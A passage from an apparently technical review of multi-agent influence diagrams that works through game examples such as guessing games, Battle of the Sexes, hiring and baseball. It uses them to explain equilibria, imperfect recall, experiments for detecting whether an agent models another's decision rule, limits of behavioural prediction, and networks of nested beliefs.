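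The game has three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each goes to their own favourite with probability two thirds. In the third, they meet with probability four ninths, and each expects a payoff of two thirds, which is less than either would get if both always went to the event the other prefers. Each equilibrium gives a different acyclic model, and the graph does not determine which one describes the players.

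A question about such a game can have a set of answers. Hammond and colleagues work this out for the hiring game in which a job is worth 5 to the worker. If half of all workers are hard-working, there are three kinds of equilibrium:

| Who takes a degree | Whom the firm hires | Worker's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers | All graduates and 80% of the rest | 4 |
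| Everyone | All graduates and at most 60% of the rest | 3.5 |

Nobody has a degree in the first equilibrium, but in the other two a worker with a degree can expect either 4 or 3.5. If somebody secretly forces a worker to take a degree, that worker can expect 3.5 in the other two equilibria, because the firm hires every graduate. In the first equilibrium, the firm's rule for graduates is never used and could be anything, so the forced worker could expect anything from −1.5 to 3.5.

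Hammond and colleagues also apply the method to a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and renewing customers different prices. In their simplified model, which uses market data from 2013 to 2018, the share of customers who switch insurer is 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% before the ban, depending on the equilibrium, and 0% or 43.2% after it. They treat the equilibria as equally likely, so the average falls from 36% to 21.6%, and they conclude that the ban reduces switching. Without the equal weights, the ban could have any effect from a fall of 72 percentage points to a rise of 43.2. Their finding about customers' welfare doesn't depend on the weights, because in every equilibrium the average customer's gain from buying insurance falls from £52 to about £23.

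### Functions instead of relations

Jørgensen and colleagues use functions in place of relations. These functions form a deterministic cyclic model, and only the object level, which has no cycles, involves chance. In their version of Battle of the Sexes, player 1's rule is a number between 0 and 1, and player 1 goes to the opera if a random draw from that range is less than or equal to that number.

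A function has to return a single rule even when several are equally good, so the number of solutions can depend on how agents break ties. Jørgensen and colleagues list all three equilibria of Battle of the Sexes as solutions, but the one in which both players randomise is a solution only if each player, when indifferent, adopts exactly the right probability. If indifferent players always went to the opera, only two solutions would remain. In the hidden-guess game, there would be no solution if the guesser always named heads when indifferent. Relations avoid this problem because they keep every tied rule.

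### First-mover rationality

An agent that plays a best response takes the other agents' rules as given. Jørgensen and colleagues also define an agent that expects the others to adapt to its rule, which they call first-mover rationality. Such an agent needs a belief model, which lists the nodes it believes to be agents and what it believes each of them wants. It then chooses its rule as follows:

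1. It considers every rule it could adopt, together with every combination of rules for the listed agents in which each is playing a best response. All other nodes keep their existing distributions.
2. It finds the combination that gives it the highest expected payoff.
3. It adopts its own rule from that combination.

If a listed agent has several best responses, this definition lets the first mover assume that the agent will play whichever one the first mover prefers. If the list is empty, the first mover plays a best response.

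In the hidden-guess game, first-mover rationality gives the guesser a positive reason to toss a fair coin. A guesser who leans towards heads expects the chooser to respond by always picking tails, and so to win with probability 1 − g, while one who leans towards tails expects to win with probability g. Both probabilities are less than one half, so the fair coin is best. The chooser reasons in the same way, and the solution is the same as before.

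Jørgensen and colleagues use first-mover rationality to explain when two agents act like one. Suppose two agents share a payoff of 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and 0 if their choices differ. If each agent best-responds to the other, there are two deterministic solutions, one where both choose 1 and one where both choose 0. A single agent making both choices would never choose the second, because its payoff is lower. First movers with accurate beliefs both choose 1, so the pair behaves like a single agent.

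The same assumption can fail badly when interests differ. In Battle of the Sexes, player 1 goes to the opera and player 2 goes to the football, each expecting the other to follow. Both end up alone with a payoff of 0. Each is right about who the agents are and what they want, but wrong to assume that the other will adapt.

### When agents forget

So far, agents have used behavioural policies, which means they randomise separately at each decision. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) show in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that a game may have no equilibrium in such policies if an agent has a poor memory. They distinguish forgetful agents, who forget what they saw or chose earlier, from absent-minded agents, who can't remember whether they have already made a decision. The object-level graph can be the same for both, but the mechanised graph differs because a forgetful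 agent has a separate rule for each decision, whereas an absent-minded agent has one rule with arrows to several decisions.

In one example, Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, when he has forgotten what he submitted. He forfeits if the two moves differ. Suppose Bob is the chooser in the hidden-guess game and a forfeit counts as an ordinary loss. If he submits heads with probability p and confirms heads with probability q, he wins with probability pq when the guesser names tails and (1 − p)(1 − q) when the guesser names heads. The smaller of these is at most one quarter, so a guesser who knows Bob's policy can limit his chance of winning to a quarter or less. But if Bob knows the guesser's policy, he can win at least half the time by submitting and confirming the side that the guesser names less often. An equilibrium would have to satisfy both bounds,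 which is impossible, so none exists.

Bob could solve his problem by tossing a coin beforehand, writing the result down and using it for both moves. This is a mixed policy, in which an agent randomises once at the start to choose a complete set of deterministic rules. Bob then wins half the time, and he and the guesser are in equilibrium if each tosses one fair coin. In the graph, the written result is a new node with arrows to both of Bob's decisions.

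Fox and colleagues set out what guarantees an equilibrium:

| Condition | Kind of equilibrium that must exist |
| --- | --- |
| The whole relevance graph has no cycles | Deterministic rules |
| No agent's own decisions form a cycle | Behavioural policies |
| None | Mixed policies |

The open-guess game meets the condition in the top row. The hidden-guess game meets only the middle row's condition, because its cycle is between different agents. Bob's two decisions rely on each other, so only the bottom row applies to him.

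Mixed policies guarantee an equilibrium, but they can be worse for an absent-minded agent than randomising at each decision. In a well-known example, a driver gets 0 for taking the first exit from a motorway, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving on. At each exit, she can't remember whether she has already passed one. A deterministic rule makes her do the same thing at both, so she gets 0 or 1. A mixed policy, which picks a deterministic rule at random, therefore can't give her more than 1 on average. If she instead leaves with probability one third at each exit, her expected payoff is 4/3.

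A game may have no subgame perfect equilibrium even when agents can use mixed policies. Hammond and colleagues construct an example with a forgetful agent.

### Correlated equilibria

Agents can also share a source of randomness. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a set of deterministic rules and recommends to each agent its own rule, and no agent can gain by disobeying. For example, the couple in Battle of the Sexes could toss a coin to decide where they both go. Each would expect a payoff of 1.5, compared with two thirds in the random equilibrium without a mediator. Every Nash equilibrium in mixed policies is also a correlated equilibrium, so a correlated equilibrium always exists.

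Fox and colleagues define a variant of correlated equilibrium in which the mediator reveals each recommended action only when the agent has to act. They apply it to a hiring game between Alice and an employer, Bob. Alice is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and she can send Bob one of two signals, neither of which affects her payoff. Bob gets 10 for hiring a hard worker, 0 for hiring a lazy one and 6 for hiring nobody. Alice gets 4 from a job if she is hard-working and 6 if she is lazy. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, Bob never hires her, because a lazy Alice can copy any signal that would get a hard-working Alice the job.

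Under the new scheme, the mediator picks one of the signals at random as a password and reveals it to Alice only if she is hard-working. A lazy Alice has to guess and is right half the time. When Bob sees the password, the chance that Alice is hard-working is therefore two thirds, and his expected payoff from hiring her is 6.67. Alice's expected payoff rises from 0 to 3.5 and Bob's from 6 to 6.5. The scheme requires a mediator who can tell whether Alice is hard-working, which Bob does not know.

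### The two-mice objection

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and others proposed measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal by how well its behaviour can be predicted from the assumption that it pursues that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that causal models of this kind fail when agents influence each other. In their example, two mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and see the other's decision, and they decide simultaneously. The resulting graph has a cycle, so its joint distribution no longer factorises. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that MAIDs can handle such cases, but only by using game theory and making assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating and what they know about each other. They add that the computation needed to solve the game grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

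Rajcic and Søgaard draw a cycle between actions because their description of the situation requires each mouse to see the other's decision before making its own. That is impossible for the mice, as it is for the players of the guessing game. Without this requirement, the object-level graph is acyclic, and any remaining cycle is between decision rules, where it does no harm. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a mouse who sees the other's move may still need to know the other's decision rule, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. Employers face the same problem in the hiring game, and s-reachability detects it.

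They are also right that the analysis needs game theory, but this is a strength if the mice respond to each other. Suppose the cheese is on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right otherwise, and the mice share it equally if they both find it. If mouse b always goes left, mouse a can expect 0.3 of the cheese by going left and 0.4 by going right. A mouse that wants cheese should go right, even though the cheese is more likely to be on the left. An analyst who left mouse b out of the model would see mouse a go right and wrongly conclude that it was not very interested in cheese.

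The analyst can reach the correct conclusion without solving the game, which has three equilibria, by observing mouse b's rule, substituting it into the graph and checking whether mouse a is playing a best response. Mouse b then becomes a chance node, and the analyst no longer needs the assumptions about cooperation and common knowledge. However, a best response to one rule is weak evidence of a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues count something as an agent only if it responds rationally to every setting of the other mechanisms, so the analyst should also check how mouse a responds when mouse b follows a different rule.

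The objection about the computation required is stronger. Fox and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium in mixed policies is PPAD-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Even checking whether one agent could achieve a given payoff against known decision rules is NP-complete in graphs with a simple, tree-like structure. It becomes manageable if the agent also has few decisions and few observations at each. For larger systems, it may help to treat groups as single agents. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels, and tried to predict how the results would change if the citizens' preferences changed. When each country adopted its median vote, treating countries as agents reduced the prediction error by 89% compared with assuming no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, treating countries as agents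 increased the error by 9%.

Equilibrium models also do not describe how agents learn. Jørgensen and colleagues note that learning algorithms can cycle without settling on a solution. If two mice kept adjusting to each other in this way, both would be pursuing the cheese, but an analyst who assumed they had reached an equilibrium would predict their behaviour badly.

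## Finding out from data whether a model tracks the decision rule

So far, the analyst has known how the players choose their rules and could work out from the game which rules depend on which others. With real agents, the analyst has to find this out from data. A record of past play gives part of the answer, and the rest requires experiments in which the analyst changes one thing about the game and sees who reacts.

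### What a record of play contains

The simplest way to use a record of an agent's behaviour is to count how often it chose each action. If the record also includes what the agent observed, it can reveal the agent's decision rule. Neither the action frequencies nor the decision rule shows how the rule would change if the payoffs did.

In the hidden-guess game, the chooser observes nothing, so the chooser's rule is just a probability of heads, and the analyst can estimate it by counting. If the rule stays the same for 100 rounds, the proportion of heads will usually be within 10 percentage points of that probability. In the open-guess game, the chooser sees the guess, so the analyst has to count the choices after each guess separately. Suppose the guesser names heads half the time. A chooser who tosses a fair coin and a chooser who follows "oppose" both pick heads half the time, but the guesser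 wins half the rounds against the first and none against the second. The separate counts reveal this difference, but only for guesses that the guesser actually makes. If the guesser always names heads, the analyst cannot tell "always tails" from "oppose", however many rounds are recorded.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the methods that software agents use to learn about each other. In fictitious play, one of the oldest, each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as in the past. Later methods keep a separate count for each kind of situation, and the designer must choose which situations to distinguish. Predictions are unreliable if there are too few, and learning is slow if there are too many. If each player has two actions, accounting for both players' moves in the last five rounds requires 4^5 = 1,024 separate counts.

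A modeller can learn faster with type-based reasoning, which means listing a few possible rules and using the observed actions to calculate how likely each one is. Suppose the list contains only "heads 70% of the time" and "heads 30% of the time", and both start out equally likely. After three heads and one tails, the odds are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favour of the 70% rule. But Albrecht and Stone warn that the modeller cannot tell from these calculations if every rule on the list is wrong. If the chooser alternates between heads and tails, the odds return to 1 to 1 after every second round, so the guesser never settles on either rule and misses the predictable pattern.

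Some methods predict what an agent would do under new payoffs by estimating its utility function from its actions, then calculating what would maximise that function in the new situation. These methods assume that the agent is rational, in the sense that it maximises something, and their predictions are only as reliable as that assumption.

### Raising the other player's prize

Suppose the players in the hidden-guess game are in equilibrium, each picking heads half the time. The organiser then openly raises the guesser's prize for matching on heads from 1 to 3. For the guesser to be indifferent again, the chooser's probability of heads, c, must satisfy 3c = 1 − c, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A forecaster who relies on the old frequencies expects to win 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 per round by naming heads, but wins only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 on average.

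The forecaster had the right rule for the old game but did not know how the rule depended on the prize. Guessing heads is still as good as guessing tails, since both yield 0.75 on average. But if a round costs 1 to play, the forecaster expects a profit of 0.5 and instead loses 0.25 on average. If the forecaster always guesses heads, a chooser who notices will always pick tails, and the forecaster will win nothing.

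The chooser's own payoffs have not changed, so a self-interested chooser has no reason to change their behaviour unless they expect the guesser to react to the new prize. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) call an agent "other responsive" if a change in other agents' payoffs alone can ever change its behaviour, and they make this part of their definition of strategic behaviour. They wanted a criterion based on behaviour because the same behaviour can often be described both with and without beliefs about other agents, so a description that omits such beliefs doesn't show that the agent is nonstrategic.

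Other responsiveness is not enough by itself, because an agent may care about other people's payoffs without predicting what they will do. The new prize affects different choosers differently:

| How the chooser decides | Heads before | Heads after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plays the equilibrium rule | 50% | 25% |
| Best-responds to a guesser who thinks the chooser tosses a fair coin | 50% | 0% |
| Maximises the two players' total payoff | 50% | 100% |
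| Considers only their own payoffs | 50% | 50% |

All of them choose at random if they are indifferent. The chooser who maximises the total payoff picks heads because only a match on heads gives a payoff of 3. This chooser does not need to predict what the guesser will do. To exclude such cases, Wright and Leyton-Brown also require a strategic agent to respond to its own incentives, in a weak sense. Suppose one action is best for the agent whatever the others do, and the payoffs then change so that some alternative is better whatever they do. The agent's behaviour must then change in some way. An agent that maximises the total fails this condition. For example, suppose action A gives it 2 and the other player nothing, while action B gives it nothing and the other player 2. If the two actions swap payoffs, the agent's own best action changes from A to B, but both actions still total 2, so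 its behaviour stays the same.

Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that an agent who responds to its own incentives in this way either is strategic or could be acting on a single score for each outcome, calculated by the same formula every time, but never both. The theorem excludes formulas that encode several payoffs in the digits of one number. Agents that pick the action with the best possible outcome, the best worst case or the smallest possible regret are nonstrategic, because these criteria depend only on the agent's own payoffs.

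To test the guesser in this way, the analyst has to change the chooser's prize. If the chooser gets 3 for winning with heads, the guesser's equilibrium probability of heads rises to 3/4. Changing the guesser's own prize leaves that probability at one half, the same as for a guesser who tosses a coin without thinking about the chooser at all.

An agent can pass both of Wright and Leyton-Brown's conditions while being wrong about the other player. The chooser in the second row of the table expects the guesser to name heads every time and would keep picking tails even if the guesser never named heads. The analyst can therefore change a prize to find out whether an agent reasons about another's incentives, but has to change the other agent's decision rule to find out whether the agent tracks the rule actually in use.

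### Changing one mechanism at a time

Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding the arrows of a graph does this: the analyst varies one variable, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether the remaining one responds. Their mouse on the ice shows why it is important to hold the others fixed. With the original settings, which are in the top row of the table, a mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The other rows repeat the calculation for different settings:

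| Chance of slipping | Chance that cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left | Best rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

If the experimenter moves the cheese and lets the mouse learn about it, the mouse switches to going left, so there is an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. Making the ice more slippery has the same effect. But if the experimenter makes both changes at once, the mouse keeps going right and seems not to respond to either. The last row shows that a change can also be too small to produce a response, so the experimenter has to try a range of values.

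The procedure can also separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use tests like this to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities, and prove that under certain assumptions the result is the correct game graph.

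With two agents, the analyst also varies one agent's decision rule. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the guesser in the hidden-guess game models the chooser's rule. The analyst controls this rule, for instance by making the chooser use a biased coin, and lets the guesser learn about each change. At first, the chooser has a 70% chance of choosing heads.

| Change | Held fixed | Rational guesser's response | Arrow |
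| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooser's chance of heads falls to 30% | All payoffs | Switches from heads to tails | C̃ → G̃ |
| Guesser's prize for matching on tails rises to 3 | Chooser's rule | Switches to tails, worth 0.9 against 0.7 | M̃ → G̃ |
| Chooser's prize for winning with tails rises to 3 | Chooser's rule, guesser's payoffs | None | No arrow Ñ → G̃ |

If the analyst made the last change without controlling the chooser's rule, the guesser might well respond, but only because the chooser had responded first. Kenton and colleagues find the same pattern in an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. If the environment starts to respond differently to the actions, the critic's rule changes, and the actor's rule changes only because the critic's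 has. A modeller who treats the actor as an ordinary chance node can wrongly conclude that the system as a whole isn't trying to influence its environment.

The procedure assumes that agents respond optimally in every situation and break ties in a fixed order. Without a fixed order, a guesser facing a fair coin might switch from heads to tails for no reason, and the analyst would attribute the switch to whatever had just changed. Fixed tie-breaking can leave the hidden-guess game without a solution when both players adapt, but the analyst avoids this problem by controlling every mechanism except the one being measured. The procedure can also miscount agents, because it attributes all the decisions of a person and a robot with the same utility to a single agent.

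The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. The guessing game has four nodes and four mechanisms, so there are 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs to test, each under many settings of the other variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that faster methods exist but usually need further assumptions. An analyst who only wants to know whether the guesser models the chooser's rule can concentrate on the chooser's and guesser's mechanisms.

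The ordinary game graph may not show that a model could track the decision rule. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop content recommenders from nudging people towards more extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. The designers would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of for real clicks. In the game graph, the recommender then has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if the designers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions, and with them the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to the way it influences people. The game graph is the same however the designers built the model, and only the mechanised graph shows the difference.

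### Changes that only some agents can see

An agent can adapt its decision rule to a change only if it knows about the change. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention "pre-policy" if it happens before the agents choose their rules, so they can all adapt, and "post-policy" if it happens afterwards, when none of them can. In repeated play, Kenton and colleagues treat a change made in every round as pre-policy, because the agents can learn about it, and a change made in a single round, after learning has settled, as post-policy.

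Mishra and colleagues extend this to interventions that only some agents see. For example, a worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a hiring quota that the worker doesn't know about. They prove that the analyst can always arrange the changes in a sequence so that each agent's beliefs about the game are exactly right at some stage. The analyst may have to undo one change before making another. The analyst then solves the game at each stage and fixes the decision rules of the agents who see no further changes.

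The example is a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob. Each serves 1 year if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that one serves 5 years and the other goes free. Someone then adds a reward for mutual cooperation, so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. In the game Alice sees, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If she chooses between cooperating and defecting at random while Bob defects as before, they serve an average of 4.5 years in total, compared with 4 before the reward. This result depends on how Alice chooses between the equilibria. Defecting is still never worse for her, so a cautious Alice would defect and the reward would make no difference.

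Alice would behave in the same way if someone only pretended to change the payoffs. Her behaviour depends on what she has been told, and this is why hiding a change can lead an analyst to misclassify a model. Consider again the student with a glimpse, who knows that the chooser picks heads 70% of the time and also sees the choice correctly 80% of the time. Compare this student with an observer who also sees correctly 80% of the time but knows nothing about the rule. The new rule is to pick heads 10% of the time, and each percentage is the chance that the guesser names heads:

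| Guesser | No change, chooser picks heads | Choice secretly forced to tails | New rule announced, choice held at heads | New rule kept secret, choice held at heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observer | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Student with a glimpse | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

If the analyst keeps the new rule secret, the student's results are identical to the observer's. The analyst would conclude that the student only predicts the action, although the student uses a model of the rule. In Mishra and colleagues' terms, the correct test changes the chooser's rule, lets the guesser adapt, and only then forces the choice. The faulty test fixes the guesser's rule before making either change.

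The opposite mistake is to reveal that somebody is forcing the choice. If a student hears that the choice will be tails, they will name tails and so seem to have seen the choice itself.

An analyst can also miss an agent's response because the agent learns slowly. Suppose a guesser has watched 100 rounds, 70 of them heads, and always guesses the side that has come up more often so far. The chooser then switches to picking heads 10% of the time. After k more rounds, the guesser has seen about 70 + 0.1k heads out of 100 + k, so heads stays ahead until k is about 50. An analyst who stopped the experiment 40 rounds after the switch would find no response.

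Some systems will never respond to a change, however long the experiment lasts. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually stops adapting when training ends. Suppose a designer trains a network to guess a chooser's moves and then freezes it. Changing the chooser's rule before training would have produced a different network, but changing it afterwards has no effect on the network's rule. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the training process is part of the model under test.

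### What behaviour alone can establish

Often the analyst cannot experiment and has only observations from one set of conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far the analyst can use such observations to predict an agent's behaviour under new conditions. They assume the agent has an internal causal model, which the analyst can't see, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume the model is "grounded", meaning it gives the correct probabilities for the results of each action under the observed conditions. The analyst knows these probabilities too, and can observe the agent's utility, which runs from 0 to 1.

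In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure. They construct two causal models that fit all the observations perfectly. According to one model, if a second drug set every patient's blood pressure to high, treatment 0 would work for 20% of patients and treatment 1 for 80%. According to the other, treatment 0 would work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. Nothing in the system's past behaviour shows which model it has, so nobody can tell which treatment it would then choose.

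Bellot and colleagues also find the limits of this uncertainty. The system might believe that treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 by as much as 0.4, or that treatment 0 is worse than treatment 1 by as much as 0.8. The analyst can rule an action out only if some other action must be better according to every model that fits the data. For an intervention that sets a variable to z, and a utility of 0 or 1, the agent must see an advantage in action a over action b of at least

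P(z and success | a) + P(z and failure | b) − 1

If this bound is positive, the agent will not take action b. In the guessing game, suppose the chooser has picked heads 70% of the time and the guesser learns that the next choice will be forced to heads. The advantage of naming heads is at least 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, so the analyst can rule out "tails". If the chooser has picked heads only half the time, the bound is zero and the analyst can't rule out anything.

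The bound allows a guesser who knows that the choice is heads to name tails, even though heads would win, because it does not assume that the guesser knows the rules of the game. The data are consistent with a guesser who believes that naming heads would lose in exactly those rounds where the chooser would otherwise have picked tails. An analyst who also assumes that the guesser understands the payoffs can rule out "tails". Bellot and colleagues likewise find that data from several environments and assumptions about causal structure both make the predictions tighter.

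Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows something has changed but the analyst has no information about the nature of the change, no data can let the analyst rule out any action. In the guessing game, for example, if all we know is that the guesser has heard about a change in the chooser's rule, the guesser might now expect either heads or tails.

Weaker assumptions about the agent widen the limits. In the medical example, the possible disadvantages of 0.4 and 0.8 grow to 0.55 and 0.88 if the system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, a measure of the distance between distributions. If the system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health, the limits are 0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the system's idea of health to the official measure, both limits are 1, and the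 observations are useless for predicting what the system will do.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

An agent may predict another agent correctly but fail to use the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others "literal theory of mind" and the ability to respond well to them "functional theory of mind". They argue that most tests of language models measure only prediction. They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always made the same move. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured regret, which is how much less the model scored per round than the best response would have. A player who picks at random has an expected regret of 1.

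| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple learning algorithm | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

LLaMA-2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played barely better than chance. The distilled DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, played well but often gave wrong predictions when asked. Against partners who reacted to its moves, it did worse than the simple algorithm in rock, paper, scissors, with a regret of 0.906 compared with 0.224, but better in a repeated Battle of the Sexes, with 0.045 compared with 0.468.

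Giving the models better information did not close the gap. Even when Riemer and colleagues told another model, LLaMA-3 70B, its partner's next move, its regret in rock, paper, scissors was still 0.238. The distinction applies to any agent, but all these models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the figures are a poor guide to what those can do.

In a mechanised graph, the agent's prediction and its move are separate nodes, and each needs its own test. When the partner switches from always playing rock to always playing scissors, LLaMA-2's prediction changes but its move hardly responds, so there is a path from the partner's rule to the prediction but little or no effect on the move. An analyst who tested only one node would therefore reach a different conclusion about whether LLaMA-2 tracks its partner's rule depending on which node they chose.

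The equilibrium strategy in rock, paper, scissors is to play at random, so a player who does this and ignores the partner can look perfectly rational. Tests should therefore use partners who depart from equilibrium, in games where the best response depends on the partner. Riemer and colleagues suggest measuring this dependence by the average regret of an agent that plays the best response to one partner while facing another, chosen at random. In rock, paper, scissors with partners who each repeat one move, the average regret is 1 per round. In a single prisoner's dilemma it is zero, because defecting is best against everyone, so a test based on that game could not show whether an agent adapts to its partner.

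### When an action predictor is enough

An action predictor can be good enough if the other agent's rule is fixed, the conditions don't change and the other agent can't see the prediction. The same is true of a simple count of past choices, even though it passes the path test.

If a chooser picks heads with probability 70% in every round, a guesser who counts past choices will soon guess heads every time and win 70% of the rounds. Nobody can do better without seeing the choice, whatever the chooser's reason for favouring heads. A frozen network can also be a fixed opponent of this kind. But if its input includes the history of the game, its moves may vary from round to round even though its rule never changes, so the guesser would need a separate count for each relevant history.

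If the chooser's rule changes, a simple count of past actions can take a long time to reflect the new rule, as in the 50-round example. Some of the methods that Albrecht and Stone describe give more weight to recent actions for this reason. An observer who sees the choice correctly 80% of the time is still right 80% of the time after the change, but someone who knew that the chooser now picks tails 90% of the time could be right 90% of the time by always guessing tails, without seeing the choice. If the payoffs change, even perfectly measured past frequencies can mislead a forecaster, as in the example of the raised prize.

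The danger is greatest when the other agent can see the prediction. Albrecht and Stone note that most methods for inferring an agent's plans from its actions assume that the agent doesn't know it is being watched. Suppose a guesser in the open-guess game has named heads in 30% of rounds against a contrarian chooser, who has therefore picked heads in 70% of them. If the guesser relies on this count, it will switch to always naming heads, expecting to win 70% of the rounds, and will lose them all.

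## Representing a mistaken model of another agent

A guesser who trusts past frequencies and then loses every round has a mistaken model of the chooser. An ordinary MAID cannot represent that mistake, because in its solution each agent responds to the rule that the other really uses. An analyst could write a rationality relation that makes the guesser name heads whatever the chooser does, but this would reproduce only the guesser's behaviour. It would leave out the guesser's beliefs, so it would not help to predict what the guesser would do in a different game.

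### Why a belief about the action is not enough

Suppose the chooser in the hidden-guess game always picks tails, but the guesser is convinced that the choice will be heads. Adding a chance node B for the guesser's belief, set to "heads", with an information link from B to the guess, does not represent this mistake. In a MAID, B is only a signal that the guesser sees. The best response depends on the true distribution, in which the choice is always tails, so the guesser in the solution ignores the "heads" at B and names tails.

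The analyst could force the guess to follow B, but that works only until the game changes. If the organiser lets the chooser see the guess, or raises the chooser's prize for winning with tails, a belief of "heads" does not determine what the guesser would now expect. A belief about the chooser's decision rule would cover new observations but not new payoffs. To cover both, the guesser needs a whole model of the chooser's decision, including what the chooser wants, what the chooser can see and what the chooser expects the guesser to do. This model may contain a model of the guesser.

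Ordinary MAIDs can handle uncertainty about the game if all the agents start from the same probabilities. In the hiring game, the employer doesn't know the worker's type, but both sides know that 40% of workers are good. John Harsanyi showed in the 1960s how to rewrite games of incomplete information in this way, by treating each player's private information and beliefs as a "type" drawn from a shared prior distribution. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, point out that this method fails when an agent is certain of something false. If the shared prior gave the truth any positive probability, an agent who updated it correctly could never become certain of a falsehood.

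### Networks of influence diagrams

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer 2014, first published in 2008) describes a graph whose nodes, called blocks, are themselves MAIDs. One block usually describes the real situation, and the others describe ways agents might be making their decisions. Within a block, a chance node called a Mod node gives the probability that one agent assigns to another's using each block. A block can also represent the other agent as an automaton with a fixed rule.

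Beliefs nest because each block has its own Mod nodes. Bob's block may point to a block for Alice's reasoning, which points to a block for her idea of Bob's reasoning. The chain can also return to an earlier block to represent "I think that you think that I think" without end.

The analyst solves the network by converting it into one large MAID and finding an equilibrium. The conversion copies everything that happens after a decision once for each agent, since the agents may disagree about it. It then adds a decision node for the best response in each block and a chance node for what each agent expects, with the Mod node selecting the relevant block. Gal and Pfeffer prove that this never creates a cycle. A MAID can therefore contain mistaken beliefs, but only the network records which nodes stand for real events and which for imagined ones.

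In one of their baseball examples, Alice decides whether a runner should try to steal a base. Bob decides whether to order a pitch-out, which makes the runner easier to catch but is a waste if the runner stays put. The runner is slow, and both managers know it, but Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice believes the runner is fast. With a slow runner, Alice does better not to try, whatever Bob does. With a fast one, she should always try. If Alice's team is leading, Gal and Pfeffer's payoffs and probabilities give Bob these expected values:

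| | Alice sends the runner | Alice does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob orders a pitch-out | 26 | −10 |
| Bob does not | 4 | 0 |

Bob expects 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 from a pitch-out and 3.2 without one, so he should order it. Alice then keeps the runner where he is, and Bob loses 10. Gal and Pfeffer report that Bob does not order a pitch-out, but this doesn't follow from the payoffs they print. Foxabbott and colleagues describe these networks as assuming a common prior, but this example doesn't have one, because Bob imagines an Alice who is certain of something he knows to be false.

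Agents can also have doubts about themselves. In another example, Bob expects that with probability 0.3 he will give in to social pressure at the second of two pitches and order a pitch-out, whatever his best response is. The solution therefore has two strategies for each decision. The best-response strategy is what the agent should do given its beliefs, and the actually played strategy also includes the lapses. If Bob's best response were to order a pitch-out 20% of the time, he would actually order one 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of the time. Alice should respond to the 44% rate, and Bob should allow for it when he plans the first pitch. Having two strategies distinguishes a mistaken belief, which changes the best response, from a lapse, which changes only what the agent does, although the two errors look alike from outside.

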